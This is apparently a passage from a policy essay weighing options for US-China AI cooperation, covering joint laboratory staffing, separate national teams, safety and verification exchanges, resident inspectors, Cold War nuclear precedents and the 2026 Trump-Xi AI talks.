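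The laboratory could give both governments a full account of each method six months after discovering it, and require departing staff to spend their last six months on full pay but away from new research. By the time a Chinese researcher left, her government would already be entitled to almost everything she knew. If 15% of 2,000 staff left each year, the waiting period would add about 7.5% to the wage bill.

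However, a written account is a poor substitute for an experienced researcher, who knows which steps are delicate and which promising ideas failed. Her new employer will benefit from that knowledge even if it has read every report. If more researchers returned to China than to American companies, China would gain more from the same rule. A researcher could also leave early and give up the pay, although the laboratory could discourage this by holding back a bonus.

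American staff would create a similar problem, because many would want to join or return to private companies. The agreement would have to specify whether companies such as Google or OpenAI were entitled to methods that belonged to the two governments. Even if they were not, they could still hire people who knew those methods.

### Cooperation without a shared staff

These demands are hard to meet, and several depend on promises that nobody can fully check. This raises the question of how much two rivals could achieve without putting their researchers in the same building.

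The rival states could keep **separate national teams** and agree on what passes between them. Each side might build part of a system, as the Space Station's partners did, or train its own models and exchange test results in a fixed format. Machines are easier to divide this way than AI models, which do not split neatly into American and Chinese halves. If the teams trained separate models, each government would again wonder whether the other was hiding a better one.

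Another choice is to **limit exchanges to safety and verification** (checking that a state is keeping an agreement). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research and finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable. Other safety work carries more risk. A technique for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful, and tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may reveal nuclear secrets. A partner could also hide a back door in software that both sides use. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their findings show where it might be safer, but not where it would achieve most.

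Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a more detailed model. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the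 crushing showed the explosion's power.

A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up signals about its design, so the protocol that the two governments signed in 1990 let the host install a device to cut off signals unrelated to the measurement. The treaty came into force that December. Each host assumed that the visiting scientists would report everything they saw, so it controlled what they could see and did not have to investigate their loyalties.

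American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began working together after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992, the directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and their American counterparts then travelled to the Russian sites, which had been closed to foreigners. American and Russian scientists were soon running joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, and from 1994 the laboratories worked together to protect Russian plutonium and uranium from theft. Scientists who had designed weapons against each other shared basic physics and methods for guarding nuclear materials, but kept their bomb designs to themselves. American money also attracted the Russians because their economy was in crisis, whereas China's AI researchers do not need it.

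The American laboratories began a smaller programme with China in the mid-1990s. In July 1998 it led to a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Within a year, the uproar over the Cox Report's claims of Chinese espionage had ended the programme. A scandal can therefore end even modest exchanges that may have played no part in it, and a joint laboratory would be a much larger target.

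**Resident inspectors** would live near the other side's AI facilities and check particular facts, such as whether a data centre was training a model larger than the two governments had agreed to allow. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing about the work itself. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for handling the inspectors' equipment. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but the host country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own.

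Inspectors can check only the places they know about or can demand to visit. They would also struggle to notice a discovery that allowed a small, undeclared data centre to train a powerful model. A researcher in a joint laboratory might hear of such a discovery, but only if people working on the secret project talked to her.

| Arrangement | What a state can learn about its rival's work | Main exposure |
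|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory with mixed staff | How the shared work is done, day by day | Methods leave with the staff |
| Separate national teams | Whatever the agreed interface carries | Either side can hide a better model |
| Safety and verification exchanges | How the other side tests and checks its systems | Some safety methods also improve models |
| Resident inspectors | Whether declared sites keep to agreed limits | Undeclared sites and small, efficient projects |

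None of the alternatives would pool the two countries' best researchers. But if the purpose is assurance, inspectors and verification research could provide a fair amount of it while revealing far fewer methods. They could also start small, whereas a joint laboratory requires sharing valuable knowledge before either side has much reason to trust the other.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed only the more limited kinds of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held another in September 2026, this time as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super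 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a further dialogue would follow by November.

Trump ruled out closer cooperation, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more. If he is right, a joint laboratory would require the United States to give up that lead immediately. Goldstein and Salib argue that the race is too dangerous to win, but they have evidently not persuaded him.

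Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the new dialogue before the presidents met again in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Sharing testing practices could develop into the kind of exchange that Bucknall and colleagues think relatively safe. The other aims require communication between officials but do not require visiting researchers.

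Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

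United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the United States and China had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November and were again preparing for it through the trade consultations. On 16 November, during those preparations, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A joint laboratory would have to give Chinese researchers the kind of access that Washington was then restricting.
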